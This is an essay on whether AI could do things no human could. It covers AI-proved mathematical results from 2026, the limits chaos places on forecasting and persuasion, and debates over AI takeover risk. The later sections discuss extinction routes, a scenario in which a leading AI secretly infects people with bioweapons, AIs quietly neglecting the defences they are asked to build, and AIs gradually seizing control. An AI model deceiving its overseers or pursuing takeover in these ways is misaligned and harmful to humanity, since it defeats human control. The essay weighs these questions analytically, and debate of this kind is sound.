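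Calculating the discrete Fourier transform of *n* values directly takes about *n*^2 steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about *n* log *n*. MRI scanners and mobile phones now rely on it. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published a multiplication algorithm that was nearly as fast, and conjectured that *n* log *n* was possible. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven achieved it in 2019.

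Most experts thought that multiplication could go no faster than *n* log *n*. One reason, as Gasarch describes in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), is that people tend to trust a limit with a simple formula. The formula *n* log *n* looks more like a natural limit than a number such as 2.371339 does.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released methods that beat *n* log *n* for both tasks. Harvey (2026) remarks in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of the other results in the release were at least "supposed to be true", whereas this one was not. The original saving was tiny, replacing log *n* by log *n* to the power of 1 − 2^(−182). Other people soon brought the power down to about 0.99995 and checked the proof in Lean. That would save roughly 0.014% on numbers a million bits long, again ignoring constants.

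Harvey still considers this an enormous improvement, because for large enough numbers it exceeds all the progress made between 1971 and 2019. Even a small saving proves that the supposed limit was wrong.

### A limit in a different place

In November OpenAI's AI went much further and found the limit on how fast the Fourier transform can be computed, at least under one standard way of counting steps. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the theorem applies to linear circuits. Each step in such a circuit takes two values that are already available, multiplies each by any constant, and adds the results. According to the theorem, about *n* × √(log *n*) steps are enough, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of log *n*, and every linear circuit for the transform needs at least some constant times *n* × √(log *n*) steps.

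| Way of calculating the transform | Steps for *n* = 2^20, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Directly, *n*^2 | 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform, *n* log *n* | 21 million |
| The November limit, *n*√(log *n*) | 4.7 million |

For a list of 2^20 (about a million) values, log *n* is 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Maier doubts that engineers will see even this modest gain, because the theorem doesn't count the time spent moving data in memory, and the constants may be huge.

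The faster method processes many lists together. A formula predicts almost all of the results exactly, and the method then corrects the rest.

The other half of the theorem is a lower bound, a proof that no method can do a task in fewer than a stated number of steps. Mathematicians can write the Fourier transform as a square table of numbers. The proof shows that if a circuit with too few steps existed, such a table could be split into a highly repetitive part and a part that is nearly all zeros. It then shows that no such split exists.

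People had proved lower bounds of about *n* log *n* before, but only with extra restrictions. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for example, assumed that no constant in the circuit was larger than one. That restriction made a real difference, although it was natural to suspect that it didn't.

Matrix multiplication is almost the reverse case. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices in the obvious way takes about *n*^3 steps. Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and others had reached 2.376 by 1990. By 2024 it had fallen only to 2.3713. Many experts still believed that a method with exponent 2 existed. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had often doubted this because he saw no strong argument for it. OpenAI's AI reached 2.25 in October, and in November it proved that no method that uses only ordinary arithmetic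 can do better.

Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he never thought of a proof of this kind. He had planned to wait about 35 days and, if nobody improved on 2.25, to conclude that it was probably the limit. He compares this to the ancient problem of dividing an angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. For a long time people were sure that it was impossible, although they had no proof and no idea what one would look like. Pierre Wantzel proved it in 1837.

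Experts were also right about the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n* × *n* matrix. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of this on 23 November.

| Task | What many experts expected | What AI systems proved in 2026 |
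|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | At least 2^(*cn*) steps | Fewer are enough |
| 3SUM | About *n*^2 | *n*^1.9992 is enough |
| Shortest routes between all pairs | About *n*^3 | *n*^2.9995 is enough |
| Multiplying whole numbers | About *n* log *n* | Slightly fewer are enough |
| Multiplying matrices | About *n*^2 | About *n*^2.25, and no fewer |
| Calculating the permanent | More than any fixed power of *n* | They were right |

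We can't use this table to tell how often a failed search misleads people, because it contains famous problems that AI systems solved, and they failed to solve many others. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's October release solved under 10% of the problems the company had given its AI. Some of the unsolved problems may require finding a faster method that does not exist.

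The table shows that failure can mislead many experts even when they know exactly what they are looking for. By Bayes' rule, their failure still made it less likely that a faster method existed. But the search for tasks that only a much smarter mind could do is far less thorough and has a much vaguer target, so its failure should be weaker evidence that there are none.

### The Riemann hypothesis

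People thought of trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis without a smarter mind suggesting it. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and proving it has been one of the most famous goals in mathematics ever since. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and themselves. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, or 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we are counting up to.

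Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, which confirmed both versions.

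Someone reading eight hours a day, at ten seconds a line, would need about 16 years to finish the original proof but less than a month to finish the shorter one. The original was too long for anyone to follow line by line, but most of its length was evidently unnecessary.

A reader can still go through every line of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985 he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked for the idea behind it, Fortnow had nothing to say. He felt he understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

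People are at an early stage of the same process with the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson thinks people may need years to understand the recent solutions to famous problems.

Alpöge guided the approach to the proof and said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is evidence of what a mathematician and an AI can do together. It doesn't show that Claude would have succeeded alone, or that Alpöge would have failed without it.

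### Beyond people, or only not yet found?

All of these results were out of reach in the weakest sense, since nobody had yet achieved them. It is much harder to show that people could never have discovered any of them.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the best candidate for a result that humans could not have found, because an AI system found the main idea with no human input after people had failed to find it for 27 years. But simpler proofs followed, and if a short argument is enough, some human might well have thought of it eventually. We will probably never find out, because researchers now know the answer.

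The researchers also had far less help than they might have had, since no team that worked on 3-SAT was nearly as large as the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

Harvey's experience better shows how hard the results are to understand. He is one of the few people who know all the details of the 2019 multiplication method, on which the new one builds directly. After two weeks of very hard work, he understood only a small fraction of OpenAI's paper. Claude Fable 5.1, which helped him, could answer detailed questions about all of it within minutes. The difference in speed is striking, but Harvey was making progress, so his experience is not a sign of cognitive closure.

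OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, was hard to follow partly because of how it was written. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described one of its main constructions as "alien craziness". But she could say what was strange about it, and thought a more natural proof might exist.

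Nobody has shown that any of these proofs is beyond human understanding. Anthropic's page for its 3-SAT result rates people's understanding of the paper as "some parts", but the page dates from October, when people had just begun to study the method.

Whether P equals NP remains an open question. The new method for 3-SAT is still far too slow to settle it, and gives nothing new for some other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Fortnow thought a solution would need new techniques that AI would not come up with on its own (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 4 November 2026). Three weeks later, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof that P is not equal to NP was "not far". This was after the proof about the permanent, which researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for this problem. A proof that P is not equal to NP would show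 that no quick method for 3-SAT exists, so people had not missed one.

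## Where does extra intelligence stop helping?

Sceptics have a better argument than the lack of examples. At some tasks, the world limits how well anyone can do, so a smarter mind would gain little. Weather forecasting has such a limit. Some sceptics also expect low limits on forecasting world events and on persuasion, but the evidence so far doesn't show that the best people are close to those limits.

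### Blocks and hands

In an online discussion, one person imagined a universe containing only a white room and a huge pile of children's building blocks. A mouse can do nothing of note. A chimpanzee can throw the blocks about and perhaps stack a few, and a human can build towers and a simple house. It is hard to see what more a superintelligent robot could do.

The same person compared intelligence with dexterity. Human hands are more dexterous than chimpanzees' and have helped humans dominate the Earth. But a robot with a thousand perfectly dexterous hands would not be much of a threat to humanity, so humans may already have most of the benefit of dexterity, and the same might be true of intelligence.

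An ability can matter a great deal up to some level and very little beyond it. Whether intelligence is like that depends on how much there is to do. Another participant asked how high the ceiling would be if the game were the entire universe rather than tic-tac-toe. Someone else noted that cleverer people still do better at many things, so the benefits have not run out by the top of the human range. The benefits could still run out soon above that range.

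Even the block room may offer more than it seems to. The person who imagined it thought a human might eventually sharpen the blocks or set fire to them, and a chimpanzee would be unlikely to think of fire. People haven't exhausted the benefits of dexterity either. Modern computers depend on factory machines that position silicon wafers to within a few nanometres, which no human hand could do.

### Why better measurements buy so little time

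Chaos gives the sceptic firmer ground. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts slightly wrong soon becomes useless. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and a half. If forecasters measure today's weather *k* times more precisely, the forecast stays useful for an extra

1.5 × log₂ *k* days.

| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
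|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 15 |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 |

A thousandfold improvement buys only about ten doublings, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A second thousandfold improvement buys only another ten.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems. As measurements improve, the remaining errors are in smaller features and double more quickly, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first halving of the error added a day and a half, and each later halving added half as much as the one before, even endless improvement would add no more than three days in total.

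*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) estimates from detailed physical simulations that reducing today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts of daily weather by up to five days, to about two weeks in total. AI Impacts puts the present limit at about 10 days, after which simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year.

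Even a superintelligence could not build an instrument that removes measurement error completely. AI Impacts explains that quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and that in a chaotic system this uncertainty can grow large enough to matter surprisingly quickly.

### Is two weeks really the limit?

Recent work with machine learning has cast doubt on the two-week figure. GraphCast is a Google DeepMind forecasting program trained on decades of weather records. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used it to forecast weather from 2020, which they could check against what had actually happened. They repeatedly made small adjustments to the starting conditions until the forecasts matched the real weather as closely as possible. This reduced the average error at 10 days by 86%, and the forecasts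 remained useful for more than 30 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the outcome. But if the adjusted conditions were closer to the truth than the original measurements, better measurements could extend forecasts well beyond two weeks.

The adjustments may instead have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another program, Pangu-Weather. The largest reduction in its errors was 21%, four days into the forecast, so the adjustments seem to have corrected both measurement errors and quirks of GraphCast. In their earlier study of a single heatwave in 2021, much more of the improvement carried over to Pangu-Weather.

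In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather could not. When they made extremely small changes to the starting conditions, its forecasts diverged far more slowly than those of physical simulations. Anyone relying on such a model would wrongly conclude that people could forecast the weather indefinitely if they measured it well enough. I think the two-week limit is probably roughly right, although the evidence for it also comes from simulations.

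Some broad patterns in a chaotic system can be predicted far in advance. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that people can't forecast the weather on a particular day six months from now, but can sometimes tell whether there will be a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that affects weather around the world. AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed. Chaos would still prevent the superintelligence from predicting the details.

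### Steering without predicting

A mind can also get what it wants without forecasting far ahead. Pinball is chaotic, so nobody can predict where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, but one reader of the AI Impacts essay noted that an expert tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. People likewise build roofs to deal with unpredictable weather.

Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used a small amount of leftover fuel and several passes by the Moon to redirect an old spacecraft towards a comet. This worked because a spacecraft's motion near the Earth and Moon is very sensitive to small changes, and the engineers could calculate it well enough in advance.

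Steering has limits too. A pinball player who looks away for ten seconds will probably lose the ball. Steering is also much harder when other people are watching and pushing back. Chaos is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could set events in motion and know where they would lead years later, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could reach a goal by making corrections along the way.

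### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor think that many human activities are more like weather forecasting than chess. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into limits on computation (as in chess), limits inherent in the task (as in writing), and limits on knowledge (as in medical research). More computing power helps mainly with the first kind.

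In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance leaves little room for improvement at either task.

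Some experts had also thought that geopolitical forecasting suited people better than machines. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock called it an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because much of the relevant information is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable.

AI has since caught up. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won it before. But the winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as skilful, so comparisons between teams are more informative.

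*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compares how ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same questions between May and August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but had been 20 points a year before that.

Metaculus usually scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On that scale, a 20-point lead is like giving 61% to events that happen, while the other team gives them 50%. A 0.26-point lead is like giving them 50.13%.

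*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, says that the evidence is already falsifying both of their predictions. That overstates the evidence on forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast much better than trained people. A tie is consistent with that prediction, but we would also see a tie if AI were about to overtake people. Results from the next year or two should help show which is the case.

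#### How much room is left?

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses whether AI will stop near the human level. Daniel Reeves, who thinks it may, co-wrote a 2010 study comparing prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with simple statistical models. The markets' errors were only about 3% smaller than the models' for American football games and 6% smaller for box-office takings. If so many motivated people could barely improve on a simple formula, perhaps there was little left to predict.

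The blog's author replies that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable, for example by limiting what teams can spend on players, because nobody would watch if the result were obvious. But Reeves and his colleagues had already looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing team, and the markets still had only a small advantage. Geopolitical questions seem easier to predict, though. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a strategy of always guessing 50% by about three times as much as the markets did in football.

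The author then guesses how much the best possible AI might improve on people, based on comparisons with earlier advances. The table gives these guesses as the average probability such an AI would assign to events that a prediction market gave a 50% chance and that later happened.

| If AI's advantage over the best people were as large as | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Prediction markets' advantage over simple models | 54% |
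| The best forecasting team's advantage over other professionals | 56% |
| Chess programs' advantage over top players | 62% |

The author calls the calculations rough, and any of these comparisons may not be the right one. But even 54% is a larger advantage than it sounds. Suppose an AI raised half of its forecasts from 50% to 64% and lowered the other half to 36%. If those probabilities were accurate, it would give an average probability of about 54% to the events that happened. It would also win 64% of its even-money bets against the market, at least until other people adjusted their prices.

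The room for improvement also depends on the question. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) calls it far-fetched that anyone could predict who will be president of the United States in 25 years. Predicting things that change slowly, such as national borders, is less far-fetched.

#### A limit need not be nearby

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that this doesn't mean humans are near them. One piece of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Its best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day forecasting, so they probably didn't consider vastly more information than the others.

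If the other participants had been asked whether anyone could forecast events 300 days away better than they forecast events 100 days away, many might reasonably have said no and blamed chance. The results show how easily people can mistake the limit of their own ability for the limit of what can be predicted. But they don't show that the superforecasters also had much room to improve.

Sotala adds that better theories can make a subject more predictable. Weather forecasters relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until meteorologists learned which measurements mattered. Even when nobody can foresee an event, a good forecaster may be able to predict its consequences. Superforecasters have shown no ability to predict attacks like those of 11 September 2001, but could predict how governments would respond to such an attack.

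Chance is therefore a good reason to expect some limit on how accurate forecasts can be. To show that this limit is low, the sceptic would need to see much more capable AI systems fail to forecast better than people.

### Changing people's minds

AI has already beaten ordinary people at some kinds of persuasion. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an AI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The odds that someone would agree more with their opponent after the debate were also 81% higher than when the opponent was human.

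In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. They measured agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. When they combined the methods that worked best, a conversation moved people about 16 points on average, compared with people who had no such conversation.

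The most effective methods packed the conversation with factual claims, many of them false. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. Scale mattered less, since using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points. This gives the sceptic some support, because a much more capable model may be only slightly more persuasive.

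How far an argument persuades also depends on the listener. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* that an AI arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about 10 points. American voters had probably heard most of the arguments already and made up their minds.

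#### Persuasion that costs something

These studies don't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of earlier safety tests. Some of those tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. People could earn money for correct answers on a quiz while a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an AI model from 2024), tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn money if they succeeded. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it about 46% of the time with Claude and 35% of the time with a human.

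The people who followed the bad advice unknowingly acted against their own interests, but only for small sums. The human persuaders were ordinary participants recruited online, and an experienced salesman or fraudster might have done better than both them and the AI. So AI has outperformed untrained people at low stakes, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained people and presumably higher stakes.

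*AI is Not Normal Technology* also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. If the conversations contributed to the deaths, AI can terribly harm some vulnerable people by influencing them. But these cases don't show whether AI can influence such people more effectively than a person could.

Chaos may also protect people from some kinds of manipulation. AI Impacts reports that individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and suggests that this may make parts of human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence. That would make it hard to control one particular person precisely for a long time. Fraud doesn't require such control, because someone who sends a million emails only has to know that a few people will reply, and can decide what to write next after reading their answers.

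### Waiting for the evidence

Medical research, Narayanan's example of a limit on knowledge, is slow partly because biological processes take time. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, whoever designs it. A more intelligent researcher could still save a lot of time by choosing better drugs to test, or by finding a change in the blood after a month that predicts five-year survival. But someone would first have to check that the change predicts survival, and if past records didn't contain the answer, that would take five years too.

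## Why do people disagree about what this means for AI risk?

Most arguments that advanced AI is dangerous don't depend on it doing things people never could. Many copies of a fast AI might be dangerous enough, and some dangers come from criminals who use AI to do what experts can do already. The dispute about missing examples matters most for the danger that AI might defeat humanity by a method nobody had foreseen. Sceptics ask what the method would be, and the usual reply is that people couldn't be expected to know.

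### Predicting a defeat

People playing chess against Stockfish can predict that it will win, even though they can't predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares make this comparison in "Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if an AI were much better than people at steering events in the real world, we could expect it to get what it wanted even if we didn't know how.

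The comparison with Stockfish is a good answer to anyone who thinks a defeat is unlikely just because they can't describe it. But people know that Stockfish will win because chess programs have beaten them so often from an equal position. When Komodo started a match without one of its knights, it lost 5–1, so the prediction depends on what each side starts with as well as on skill. An AI would start with no army and no legal right to own anything. It would also be a threat only if it wanted something that conflicted with what people want, and showing that takes a separate argument.

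On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give other reasons to expect a much better player. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. If a machine needed a thousand consecutive transistor operations to match one firing, it could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person, doing a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. They offer this as an estimate of what is physically possible, not of what any company will build. The estimate is only about speed, so someone who believes that humans are universal learners can accept it.

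They add that an AI might need to be far ahead in only one or two respects, since groups of people have often used fairly small advantages in technology and planning to dominate others. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors. The conquistadors also had many local allies, and smallpox killed a large share of their opponents, so it is hard to tell how much their technology contributed. But if the example holds, it shows that one group can dominate another without being able to do anything the other could never have learned to do.

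### Who owes an explanation?

An AI investor once complained to the physicist Michael Nielsen that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, sympathises, although he takes the risk seriously himself. He gives three reasons why the detail is missing:

- If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, it doesn't require a superhuman mind.
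- A convincing recipe for extinction would be dangerous to publish.
- If an argument convinced enough people, they would probably act to prevent the disaster, and so make it less likely.

Nielsen points out that these obstacles would exist even if the fears were baseless. They explain why nobody has given a detailed account, but they are not evidence that a true one exists.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, tried to supply the detail. He describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then examined three known dangers:

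- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Greenhouse gases.** Some industrial gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live.

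Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. The AI would have to want it, control the necessary equipment, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating once nobody was left to maintain it. None of these obviously requires a new kind of thinking. The team could test only known dangers, so we can't infer from its work how many others there are. Extinction is also an extreme outcome to test for, since an AI could take power from people without killing them all.

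Some people place the burden of proof on the sceptics instead. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AI won't gain control through brilliant long-term plans. One reader replied that an AI needs only one plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to explain why every possible plan would fail. Nobody could do that, just as nobody could describe a plan that only a superintelligence would think of. The disagreement therefore can't be settled by waiting for either side to meet the other's demand.

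We rarely need proof before we take precautions. People insure their houses without knowing how a fire would start, because they know houses sometimes burn down. We have no record of AI takeovers, so we have to estimate the risk from other evidence, such as how capable AI systems are and how reliably people can control them.

### Can the reply defend any claim?

Someone who answers every question about how an AI would do something by saying that humans couldn't know can defend almost any claim about what AI will do. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares make claims about future superintelligent AI but no testable predictions about the systems that come before it, and calls this "more theology than science".

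They mainly object to a claim about motives, that an AI may seem friendly and still want something terrible. They compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The colleague might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without some specific sign. The objection works equally well against claims about unknown powers.

One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to the idea that only empirical evidence should count. The objection has some merit. In 1939 physicists had good reason to think that an atomic bomb was possible, though nobody had built one. But they had also put their theory to a test it could have failed, by measuring the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. A chain reaction depends on those neutrons.

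People who fear AI could answer the objection better by predicting what systems less capable than the ones they fear will do. If greater intelligence gives a large advantage in conflicts, each new generation of AI should do better against skilled people with good tools, perhaps first at hacking and later at negotiation. Narayanan and Kapoor have already made opposing predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

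### Would defenders gain the same powers?

Defenders, as well as attackers, may gain powers that nobody can name. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which criticises a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, the leading AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, then activates them with a chemical spray. In the same scenario, people can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, so Buterin finds it odd that everyone else's defences have hardly improved.

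He thinks people could greatly reduce the spread of airborne diseases with methods already under development. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid tests by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so these measures would be roughly enough to stop even measles. He also expects AI to find flaws in software before companies release it and to warn people when another AI is manipulating them.

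Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly AI could defeat any particular attack if it prepared in time. But in his scenario nobody has learned how to make AI loyal. The AIs that people would ask to build defences are on the attacker's side, and could quietly neglect the defences that mattered. Kokotajlo fears that even a friendly AI only six months behind would lose, perhaps because the stronger AI would think of a strategy that the friendly one hadn't. Tom Davidson, who also took part in the discussion, thought that six months would matter little, because an AI would need years to build the factories and other infrastructure for a takeover.

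A third participant argued that Vitalik was wrong to go through the attacks one by one, because a hostile superintelligence would probably have a better method than any we could plan for. But people can't list the defences that a friendly superintelligence would invent either, so this usual reply about missing examples doesn't by itself favour the attacker.

We need some further reason to think that attack is easier than defence before we can conclude that attackers would win. One possible reason is that an attacker needs only one method to work, while defenders have to stop every method. But Vitalik argues that an AI with a powerful position to lose might not risk an attack that had a good chance of even partly failing.

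### Does intelligence turn into power?

A mind could be far more intelligent than people and still not be able to control them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can easily buy drinks from across the ocean. Grace explains that Bob is more powerful because his society has shared and saved its discoveries.

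An AI twice as smart as any human would not have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it.

Grace adds that intelligence brings people only moderate rewards. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone of average IQ. She also notes that elephants are much smarter than gnats but don't rule them.

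Barak and Edelman find a similar pattern in test scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Male heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much as the doctors, and members of parliament scored about 0.7 above. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, we would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

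They argue that long-term plans depend on too many unpredictable people and events, so extra thinking soon stops helping. They expect AI to be much better at engineering than at running a company. They therefore think people who used AI for shorter tasks could compete with an AI that pursued plans over many years.

The Swedish figures show that leaders need qualities besides intelligence, but not that more intelligence would be of little use to them. Some of the highest scorers may prefer medicine to management. A mind far above the human range might also gain advantages that comparisons between people don't reveal.

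Vitalik wrote in 2025 that the length of task AI could complete on its own had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would go from completing a day's work to completing a working year's in under five years. Barak and Edelman could reply that people can check most of these tasks as soon as the AI finishes them, whereas a company may need ten years to find out whether its strategy was right.

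Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and not intelligence, which they think nobody can measure on a single scale. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2030 scenario, answers in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* with a joke paper that uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It isn't clear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is, and the group thinks a superintelligence would be just as clearly smarter than people. This is a good answer to the point about measurement, but it doesn't answer the point about power, since people control jumbo jets despite their size.

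Human institutions may also be hard to take over or replace. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, accuse some writers of treating human-level AI as an alkahest, the liquid alchemists hoped would dissolve anything. They think these writers expect AI to remove whatever is wrong with our institutions and leave only progress.

Grace raises some of the best objections to her own argument. AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what society knows and at working together, so they could have the advantages that made Bob powerful. She also notes that progress in some fields depends on the single best mind. An AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could solve a problem that no human can. Some of the mathematical results of 2026 may be examples.

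But people may refuse to let AI systems own property, hold office or earn money for themselves. Grace concludes that the risk to humanity's survival is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see why anyone would think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

### Speed and numbers

When DragonGod asked whether AI could ever think something that no human could understand, several people replied that the answer doesn't matter for AI risk. One wrote that if an AI became powerful enough to destroy humanity, it wouldn't matter whether its advantage was one of kind or only of degree. Another pointed out that an AI could be good at chemistry, law, advertising and political campaigning, and could work on millions of tasks at once, while a person is good at a few subjects and does one thing at a time.

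Suppose a company ran 100,000 copies of an AI that was as good as a typical Manhattan Project worker and thought ten times as fast. Using only ideas that people could have had, the copies could do three years of the project's thinking in less than four months. The whole project would take much longer than that, because they couldn't build reactors or enrich uranium ten times as fast.

DragonGod doubts that more computing power would help this much, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If there are ten options at every step, a planner with a million times as much computing power can look only six steps further ahead. This growth limits a planner that checks every option, but good chess programs ignore most moves. It also doesn't stop a company from giving each copy of an AI its own short task.

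Grace thinks the total amount of thinking that AI does may determine whether it could take over. If all the world's AI systems were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. She also distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from a gradual one, in which AI systems slowly gain wealth and influence until people have lost control. The gradual version doesn't require a secret weapon, because it depends on how much work AI systems do and what people allow them to keep.

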